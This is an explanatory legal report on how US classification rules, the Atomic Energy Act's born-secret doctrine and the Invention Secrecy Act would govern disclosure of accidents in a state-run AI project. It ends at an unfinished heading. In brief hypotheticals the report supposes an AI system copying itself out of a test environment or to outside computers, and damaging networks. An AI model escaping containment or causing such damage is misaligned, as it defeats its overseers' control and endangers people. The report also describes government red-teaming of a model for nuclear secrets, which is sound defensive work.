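# Secrecy laws and national-security exemptions that would govern a state-run AI project

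## What a state-run AI project would be and how official secrets are made

In a state-run AI project, a government develops advanced artificial intelligence, either itself or through a company or laboratory working under its control. Such a project could have accidents. Its AI system might, for example, copy itself out of a test environment or damage a network it was supposed to defend. If that happened, would the law require the people in charge to tell outsiders, or even allow them to?

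Secrecy laws forbid people to disclose certain information. In the United States, they mostly protect classified information, which an authorized official has marked secret under the president's executive order on classification. National-security exemptions take military, defense or intelligence activity out of a law's reach, so the project does not have to make disclosures that the law requires of other developers. An exemption lets the people in charge stay silent but does not forbid anyone to speak.

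Suppose a law requires AI developers to report serious accidents to a civilian regulator, and an accident happens at a defense laboratory. If the law exempts defense work and the accident report is classified, the laboratory doesn't have to report the accident and its staff aren't allowed to. If the law exempts defense work but no official has classified the report, the laboratory can choose whether to publish it. If the law has no exemption but the report is classified, the laboratory must still report the accident, but it can send the details only to officials allowed to read them under the secrecy rules.

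An exemption from public-access laws can cover records that are not classified. CBS News, in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026), reported on draft legislation proposed by the US Department of Defense that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label agencies use for sensitive material that no official has classified. Under such a law, the department could refuse a citizen's request for an accident report without first showing that the report met the tests for an official secret.

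### Three forms of a state-run project

How much government involvement makes a project state-run depends partly on the definition. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) sets a demanding test: the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquire the finished model, and decide how to use it. A project would not qualify if a company trained the model under close federal supervision and then sold it, or trained it independently and had to hand over a copy.

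Projects that pass can take at least three legal forms. The government can own and operate the laboratory, as the Department of the Navy does with the Naval Research Laboratory. It can own the site and hire a private operator, as the Department of Energy does at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Or it can sign a classified contract with a private company, which does the work on its own premises with its own staff and may keep a copy of the model.

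The project's form matters because some laws bind federal agencies, some bind companies, and some apply to information whoever holds it. A reporting law written for companies may not cover a Navy laboratory, but it may cover a contractor unless it exempts the contractor's defense work. The contractor's commercial models, privately funded research and work for other customers may all fall under ordinary law even when its government project does not.

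Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely each arrangement was, assuming that someone in the United States builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the first to do it, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. That 34% included 14 points for a consortium of several laboratories, 9 for a single private contractor, 4 for a single government laboratory, 4 for nationalizing a company midway, and 3 for compelling a company by law. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count both the Navy's arrangement and Livermore's as single government laboratories. Eleven people's judgments from 2025 are weak evidence for the exact odds, but the ranking is more useful. It suggests that private companies would probably do much of the work, and a consortium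 could combine all three legal forms in one project.

The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project, and a 54% chance that a civilian department such as Energy would. An exemption for military or intelligence work might not cover a civilian department's project, even if the technology were identical.

Published designs also mix government and private roles. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be Energy. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run frontier AI development from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose that officials only supervise at a high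 level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the leading AI companies supply the expertise. One option is for the Energy Department to sponsor a consortium of federally funded research and development centers, the same type of institution as Livermore. Investors would earn returns from any models the project could safely sell, so the project might produce both official secrets and commercial products.

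*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, similarly lists nationalization, an independent government project and a public-private partnership as routes to a national project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes two arguments for partnership: companies are most likely to participate willingly if they can profit, and partnership gives access to their expertise and resources. Current policy also leans toward partnership. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from foreign adversaries.

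*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) plans in detail for accidents in a scenario where the US government takes direct control of developing human-level AI. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire such AI. Under the paper's design, technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a listed set of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, the paper suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, which has carried urgent warnings to the president and other top officials since 1959. The reports would go to the project's board, named people in the executive branch, and internal audit and risk teams. A project could follow this design and still tell the public nothing, so what outsiders learned would depend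 on the general law.

### How an official makes a secret

Most of that general law on secrecy comes from the president. Lauren Harper writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) that executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information the most notable exception. The current order is Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises how agencies apply it.

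Executive Order 13526 is still in force. In August 2026, ISOO's director, Michael D. Thomas, wrote in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that it defines the rules for classification. The regulation that implements it, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, cites it, and no later order, as its authority. Obama's order revoked one from 1995 along with its 2003 amendments, and a president who wanted different rules for an AI project could replace Obama's in the same way, without Congress.

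Under Executive Order 13526, four conditions must hold before anyone can classify a piece of information for the first time.

1. The person deciding must have original classification authority. The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
2. The US government must own the information or control it, or someone must have produced it by or for the government.
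3. The information must fall within one of eight subject categories.
4. The official must conclude that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national defense or foreign relations, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave".

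The eight categories are military plans, weapons and operations; information from foreign governments; intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; programs for safeguarding nuclear materials; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and projects relating to national security; and weapons of mass destruction. Information about an accident in a state-run AI project would easily fit at least one of them. For example, an honest account of how a military AI system failed would describe its vulnerabilities. The more useful the account would be to an outside safety researcher, the more easily an official could explain how an adversary could use it.

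The order sets some limits on classification. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower. Basic scientific research may not be classified unless it clearly relates to national security, and no one may classify information to conceal error. Agencies must also mark which portions of a document are secret, so an accident report could in principle circulate with its classified paragraphs removed. These limits operate mainly inside the executive branch, and the order creates no rights that a private person could enforce in court. It also allows an official to classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the tests for classification. A log of minor AI failures might qualify, because the pattern could expose a weakness that no single entry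 does.

Few secrets begin with a fresh decision on all four conditions. Once an official has classified a subject, other staff carry the marking over whenever they summarize or reuse the material. They also follow written classification guides that set out in advance what is secret. This process, called derivative classification, needs no special authority. In 2017, Harper notes, ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. ISOO has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were too poor. An AI project might therefore decide whether accidents are secret long before one happens. If its guide listed the model's failure modes as Secret, an engineer writing up a failure would just apply that label.

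Under the order, a government contractor's employee who produces information that seems to need classification, but who has no authority to classify it, must protect it as if it were classified and send it promptly to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials can also classify a previously undisclosed document, such as an unmarked accident report, after a member of the public has requested it. They must review the document individually, and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision.

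Secrecy under the order is supposed to be temporary, so the official sets a date or event for declassification. This is normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25, with longer periods for a few subjects such as human intelligence sources. Even the normal limit could leave people waiting a decade for information they need to learn from an AI failure.

### Who may know

To read a classified document, a person needs a favorable decision on eligibility, commonly known as a security clearance, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that he or she requires the specific information for an authorized government function. Without that determination, a university scientist who has a Top Secret clearance and has spent a career studying AI failures would not be entitled to read a classified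 report about one, and neither would a cleared engineer in another part of the same project.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied this principle unusually strictly. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes two basic rules. People received information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much as the job required. The rules bound employees of private corporations and universities as well as soldiers and officials. Quist reports that this compartmentalization seriously delayed the work at least once, and that it allegedly almost led to a criticality incident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction, at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge. The allegation is plausible, since workers who do not know what a material is for cannot judge when they are handling it dangerously.

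Today's closest equivalent is the special access program, a classified program that limits access more tightly than its classification level alone would require. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Unless a statute requires the program, the order says they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal access rules would not protect it. The number of people with access should ordinarily be "reasonably small". An agency head may limit even ISOO's access to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs. Because the energy secretary is one of the six officials, the civilian project that Harris and Harris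 consider most likely could become a special access program as easily as a military one.

Under the order, government and contractor employees who break the rules can be reprimanded, suspended without pay, removed or denied access to classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes the criminal laws that also apply. When it is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head or a designee may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible to receive it. For example, if a military AI system were about to disable a hospital's power supply, officials could lawfully warn the hospital. The provision does not require them to do so, and if they do, they must keep both the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum. The information remains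 classified after disclosure.

### Work that the ordinary system does not reach

Officials can classify information under Executive Order 13526 only if it has a sufficient connection to the government. When a company trains a model with its own money, for its own purposes and outside any government contract, the government does not own the result and the company has not produced it for the government. No official can classify it under the order, however dangerous it may be, unless the government controls it. By contrast, nuclear information that counts as Restricted Data can be secret even when a private person creates it without government help.

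The boundary can therefore run through a single company. Its engineers might build a classified version of a model for the Pentagon and a commercial version on the same foundations. If a flaw in those foundations caused an accident in the commercial version, the classification order would not stop the company from describing what it had learned from its own private work. But if the flaw were found only in the classified version, an engineer who described it could lose their security clearance and their career.

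A government that wanted to close the gap could try to bring the private work into the classification system. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense, although how far the act would permit a takeover of AI development without the approval of Congress or the courts is contested. Work under such a contract would be produced for the government, so officials could classify it. Without a contract, their power to classify the work would depend largely on the meaning of "control", which the order does not define. The power to halt a company's training run is control over the company's conduct, but it is far from obvious that it amounts to control over everything the company's researchers know.

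## The Atomic Energy Act and information secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear information in a category called Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government has declassified it. No official has to mark it first, and the Act applies to a private person who creates it at home as well as to a weapons laboratory. This is called the born-secret doctrine, or "born classified" in older writing. It could apply to an AI company that had never signed a government contract, because a capable model might derive nuclear secrets on its own.

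### What counts as Restricted Data

The statutory definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers information about any of three subjects.

1. The design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons. This covers how armed forces use the weapons as well as how engineers build them. The Act's definition of "design", which CustomsMobile reproduces on its website, takes in blueprints, the information in them and the research and development data pertinent to that information.
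2. The production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Methods of enriching uranium belong here.
3. The use of special nuclear material in the production of energy. Read literally, this covers the workings of civilian power reactors. A nuclear power industry can exist because the government has declassified much of that information.

The definition contains no test of harm, and it applies even if the government does not own or control the information. Officials consider harm only when deciding whether to remove information from the category.

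### How information enters and leaves the category

Quist explains that information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, and that strictly speaking the government has the power only to declassify it. Someone without a security clearance could even create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it. Quist adds in a footnote that the Energy Department does decide whether particular information fits the definition.

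Who makes that decision depends on where the information came from. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, the department's director of classification normally makes it, and trained staff across the government then apply written guides to individual documents. For information that people in the United States generate privately, outside any government contract, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must decide in writing and cannot delegate the decision. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details.

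This procedure does not fit easily with the born-secret doctrine, because it is unclear whether the secretary's signature makes private information secret or only recognizes that it already was. The regulations support either reading, since one provision has the secretary determine whether private information "is classified" and another lets the department "classify" it. A scientist who published before any determination could reasonably argue that the information was not yet secret. The government could answer that a regulation cannot repeal part of a statute.

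Congress gave the power to declassify to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. The energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have since taken over its functions. They may declassify Restricted Data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". They can also transfer information to two other secret categories. With the Defense Department's agreement, they can move information mainly about the military use of weapons to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. With the agreement of the director of national intelligence, they can move information about other countries' nuclear programs to a category that intelligence agencies find easier to share. A 2013 amendment lets officials move weapon-design and foreign information back to Restricted Data.

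Ordinary classified information normally gets a declassification date, but Restricted Data is never automatically declassified, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. A leak does not declassify the information either, although an official will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Until it is declassified, people with access may not confirm that something in a newspaper or journal is accurate, or even that it is classified. Because a statute establishes the category, a president could not abolish it by replacing the executive order on classification.

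### Penalties and injunctions

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets the main penalties. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone without that intent, but with "reason to believe" that others will use the data for either purpose, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Both penalties apply whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. Disclosure without such intent or reason to believe is not a crime under that section.

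Acquiring Restricted Data with the same harmful intent also carries up to life imprisonment. The U.S. Code's *Tampering with Restricted Data* sets the same maximum for altering, concealing or destroying material that contains Restricted Data and is used in federally funded atomic research.

Under the Act's injunction section, the attorney general can ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens if the Energy Department judges that someone is about to violate the Act. The government used this power against a magazine in 1979.

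### From voluntary secrecy to statute

Physicists began nuclear secrecy before the government did. In early 1939, soon after experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons could split uranium, Leo Szilard of Columbia University started asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on fission because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. The plan failed that year, and Quist writes that this was partly because of trouble communicating with the leading French group. When the scientists raised the matter with a federal committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they censor themselves.

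By June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing American papers on fission and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Journals would eventually print them with their original dates, so that authors kept the credit. One withheld report showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. But a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

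Wartime scientists were reluctant to keep secrets forever. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* quotes a committee of seven, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, that advised the Manhattan Project on declassification in November 1945. The committee thought close control of scientific information might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

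Senator Brien McMahon's first bill would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only related technical information, but the drafters could not find a workable way to separate the two. Early in 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying reinforced doubts that the existing Espionage Act was enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore covered nearly all nuclear information and allowed release only where publication would not harm the country's defense and security. Officials found this hard to show, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little.

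The 1954 Act kept information born secret but made it easier to release. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress replaced the old standard with "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in return for a benefit. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* now lists industrial progress and public understanding among the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge. Congress also added "design" to the part of the definition about weapons.

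### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading widely, studying the *Congressional Record*, touring weapons plants and museums, and questioning Energy Department officials and physicists. Two of the book's four authors were among those physicists, and all four later gave evidence for the magazine, so the account is detailed but partisan.

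The article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", explained how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27, 1979, the magazine delivered a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the editors refused. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

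Under the government's new theory, it had to show only that the article fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the publishers had the knowledge the Act requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that Morland had obtained it from a leak, as the lawyer James Goodale wrote in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) in the *New York Law Journal*.

On March 26 Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court's final decision. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), began from the heavy presumption against prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a wartime government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Warren thought the technical parts of the article fell within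 the same narrow exception.

Warren's decision depended largely on how much of the information was already public. He read the experts' sworn statements, including one from the physicist Hans Bethe, and found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and had not appeared in public. Even where the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognize the relevant pieces and put them together. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner.

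The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren ruled that the case was different because the history described events at least three years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy.

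Warren seems to have decided the matter by comparing the possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government could result in nuclear war. This reasoning would justify a great deal of censorship, because even a slight chance of a large enough feared harm outweighs almost any loss of speech. A judge without technical training also has to rely largely on officials to estimate that chance.

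In the following months the magazine's defenders found that the government had mistakenly declassified two secret weapons reports, which then sat on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that an official mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Recent newspaper and magazine articles had only speculated about the concepts, whereas Morland described them completely and accurately.

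Readers could be sure the description was accurate because the government had said so in court. DeVolpi and colleagues complained to Senator John Glenn that officials' public affidavits had confirmed what no outsider could have verified, and the Energy Department responded by classifying the complaint.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case in September. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who had been running a design-your-own-H-bomb contest as a hobby, had pieced together a bomb design from public material and put it in a letter to another senator. The department classified that letter too, and obtained an order forbidding a student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, to print it. On September 16 a small Wisconsin paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter. The government then dropped its suit against *The Progressive*, and on October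 1 the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine ran the article in November. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

The case therefore produced no appeals court ruling on whether the government may treat a private citizen's deductions as born secret. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, thinks Warren's opinion still provides precedent. It may persuade other judges but does not bind them, and Warren had to find only that the government was likely to win. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect the government was relieved to withdraw with the doctrine undamaged. The Act delayed publication by about half a year and could not stop an amateur from reaching similar conclusions.

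### Private inventions that the government classified

Most private individuals and companies that officials have approached about Restricted Data have complied without a lawsuit. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from a hydrogen bomb article by Bethe, the physicist who supported the government in 1979. Quist reports that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies were studying gas centrifuges for enriching uranium with the commission's permission, and they stopped when the commission asked them to.

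The best-documented classification of a private invention concerns SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a process for enriching uranium with lasers. On June 26, 2001, the energy secretary determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first such determination under the rule that requires the secretary or deputy secretary to make it personally.

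SILEX was not the only private technology to be classified. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, first described it as a unique case, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium with lasers. The correction doesn't date that case, so it may have come before or after SILEX. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, remembered that the department had also considered some laser-fusion technology classified. A private company, KMS Fusion, had developed it in the early 1970s, long before SILEX. Both accounts are officials' recollections, and there may be more cases.

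Enrichment research is also an exception to the born-secret rule. Under department procedures that Quist describes, private researchers may work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. The information becomes secret only at that point, so Quist remarked that it is classified at "adolescence". In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing anyone who had demonstrated a separation process to report it, so that the commission could advise on classification. After reporting a process, its inventors might be unable to tell anyone else about it.

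### What the Act reaches in AI

If a company's model, trained only on public text, gives a user an accurate description of a nuclear warhead feature that no public source contains, the definition of Restricted Data covers that answer. The definition depends on the subject matter, not on who or what produced the information. If the model only repeats declassified textbook physics, the answer is not Restricted Data. Answers that combine public facts in a revealing way, as Morland's article did, fall in between. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson use the *Progressive* case to argue that such an answer could well be Restricted Data. That is a fair reading of Warren's opinion, but he was one trial judge.

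It is less clear whether anyone would have broken the law. The company might not know what its model had told the user, and the crime requires at least reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer that the company had such reason from the danger of the information, as they believe Warren did, especially where a company has publicly warned that its models may pose nuclear risks. But officials had told *The Progressive*'s editors, by telephone and in person, exactly what they objected to and why. A general warning about future models is much weaker evidence of what a company knew about one answer. The requirement that the energy secretary personally decide on private information adds further doubt. The regulation applies to information generated "by persons", and neither it nor the Act settles whether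 the person behind a model's answer is the developer, the user or nobody.

The government would have a much stronger case if a state-run project trained a model on Restricted Data, perhaps to help design warheads. The penalties apply to any "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", as well as to documents and instruments. If a user can get the model to reproduce a secret design, then the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) incorporate that design in any ordinary sense. The secretary would not need to decide personally if a contractor did the work, because that rule covers only information generated outside government contracts. If nobody can extract the data from the weights, their status is uncertain. A cautious official would probably still keep the whole model secret, because failed attempts at extraction do not prove that the data are gone.

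Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights might be born secret if the company publishes them, but that perhaps only the outputs would be if the company keeps the model behind effective filters. This distinction makes sense for deciding whether the company has disclosed something, but it fits the definition of Restricted Data less well, because a filter blocks certain answers without changing the weights. If the weights contain Restricted Data, giving them to an engineer without clearance could be unlawful even with the filter on.

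This would matter if a model trained on weapon designs copied itself to outside computers. Perhaps no person would have had the state of mind needed for a crime, but the copy would still contain Restricted Data. An independent researcher who found it could face up to ten years in prison for sharing it with colleagues while having reason to believe that a foreign nation would benefit. The project could not disclose the warhead information in the model. It could lawfully tell the public that the model had escaped, provided the announcement revealed no nuclear secrets and officials had not classified the event in the ordinary way.

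The Act does not cover a new training algorithm with no nuclear content, because the algorithm falls under none of the three subjects. This is true even if the algorithm makes models far more dangerous and comes from a weapons laboratory such as Lawrence Livermore. Officials there could classify it under the president's executive order, but a private company that discovered the same algorithm independently would not have created Restricted Data.

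The answer could depend on the algorithm's purpose. A technique that engineers devised specifically for simulating warheads might count as research and development data relevant to a weapon's design. A failure in an AI system that helped commanders plan nuclear strikes would probably produce data concerning the "utilization" of atomic weapons. It is unsettled how much information about the software would also be covered, since "concerning" has no obvious limit. A narrow reading would keep the targeting data secret but let engineers describe the software fault that caused the failure. Under a broad reading, the entire accident report would be secret from the moment someone wrote it.

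### The Energy Department's work with AI companies

A company cannot easily tell whether its model is revealing nuclear secrets, because the people who know the right answers are not allowed to confirm them to anyone without clearance. AI developers therefore need the government's help to test for this risk. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic had been working since April of that year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists were "red-teaming" the model Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

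*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, published by Anthropic, explains that the sensitivity of weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a company to evaluate alone. It also describes how the company went beyond tests and built monitoring tools with the government. A 2024 presidential directive, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, had already told the Energy Department to seek to develop, within 120 days, the ability to test AI models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, in both classified and unclassified tests. The directive expressly allowed the testers to use Restricted Data.

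Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, doubts the value of one such tool, a classifier meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* quotes Khlaaf's argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Morland and Hansen both worked out sensitive concepts without access to secrets, which is evidence against the first half of that argument. But their deductions fell far short of a weapon. Morland's article gave none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a builder would need, and DeVolpi and colleagues judged that a country starting from it would still face a multibillion-dollar development effort.

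Outsiders would have trouble settling the disagreement. To show that a model had revealed a real secret, a tester would have to identify which of its answers were correct, and the Act and the department's regulations forbid cleared specialists from doing that in public. The company and the government could still publish how often the model failed, if that figure disclosed nothing about weapons.

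## The Invention Secrecy Act and patent applications

If a private company uses its own money to discover a cheaper way to train AI models and then applies for a patent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the president's executive order would normally cover such a discovery.

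A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for describing the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. A published description of a new weapon could help an enemy, so the United States used secrecy orders in both world wars. According to Nestor's law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the orders then in force and exposed the inventions, so Congress extended the system into peacetime.

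### How an application becomes secret

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office screen applications for national security risks. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports on a court motion in which two federal employees' unions said that about 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work alongside their main job, spending little more than two minutes on each application. The unions had reason to play the task down, because they were fighting an order that took away their bargaining rights on national security grounds.

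The screeners work from a list of sensitive subjects, and the current list is classified. A 1971 edition is public and, according to Nestor, included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical warfare agents. The government released a 2009 edition with nearly everything but the headings blacked out. Both editions have the heading "Computers", so the current list could plausibly cover an AI invention.

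The legal test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires only that the head of the interested agency think publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If it does not, the commissioner of patents first decides whether publication might be detrimental and, if so, lets the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated defense agencies inspect the application. One of them must then conclude that publication "would" be detrimental. Under either test, once an agency notifies the commissioner of its conclusion, the commissioner must issue the order.

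The Act does not define "detrimental". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, considers it a lower standard than the "damage" that officials must expect before they classify information. That reading is reasonable, though nobody outside the government can tell how much lower the standard is in practice. Unlike the classification order, the Act does not require officials to identify or describe the harm.

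USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order. Type 1, the mildest, is meant to prevent unlawful exports while leaving the technical data as widely usable as possible, and it lets the inventor apply for patents in certain other countries. Type 2 is for applications that contain classified information, which the inventor must handle like any other classified material. Type 3 is a general order for all other cases.

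### Life under an order

A secrecy order lasts one year. The commissioner must renew it whenever the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime, an order stays in force until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency declared by the president, until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency that President Harry Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without yearly review until the late 1970s.

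USPTO continues to examine an application under a secrecy order, but stops when the patent would otherwise be ready to issue. The inventor can petition USPTO to lift or loosen the order. USPTO forwards the petition for a decision to the defense agency, which is normally the one that wanted the order. USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, but may have little to argue with, because the agency doesn't have to explain why the invention is dangerous.

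Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention it covers, or "material information" about it, faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The patent office can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits any claim against the government. Under the U.S. Code, these prohibitions don't apply to federal officials acting within their authority.

To stop inventors from avoiding the system by applying abroad first, the Act requires a license to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless the inventor applied for a US patent at least six months earlier. Willfully filing abroad without a license carries the same criminal penalties. An inventor who breaks the rule unintentionally can still lose the US patent, although USPTO can grant a license retroactively for an honest mistake. USPTO expects about 7,100 petitions a year for faster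 licenses, so this rule affects far more inventors than secrecy orders do.

### Compensation

The Act offers compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can apply to the agency that requested secrecy once the patent office has confirmed that the patent would be ready to issue without the order. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. People who made the invention as full-time federal employees cannot sue.

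In practice, inventors struggle to prove what they lost. The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) explains in *Your patent sucks* that the damages can't be speculative, but that an invention that never reached the market has no sales to use as evidence. A congressional committee reported in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real", and Nestor agrees.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic are among the few private inventors known to have received money over a secrecy order. In 2007 they applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. According to *Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026), the government imposed the order in January 2009, and the Air Force refused to compensate them in 2012. The couple sued in 2014 and received their patent in January 2015, after the government had lifted the order. They settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according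 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

### The number of orders

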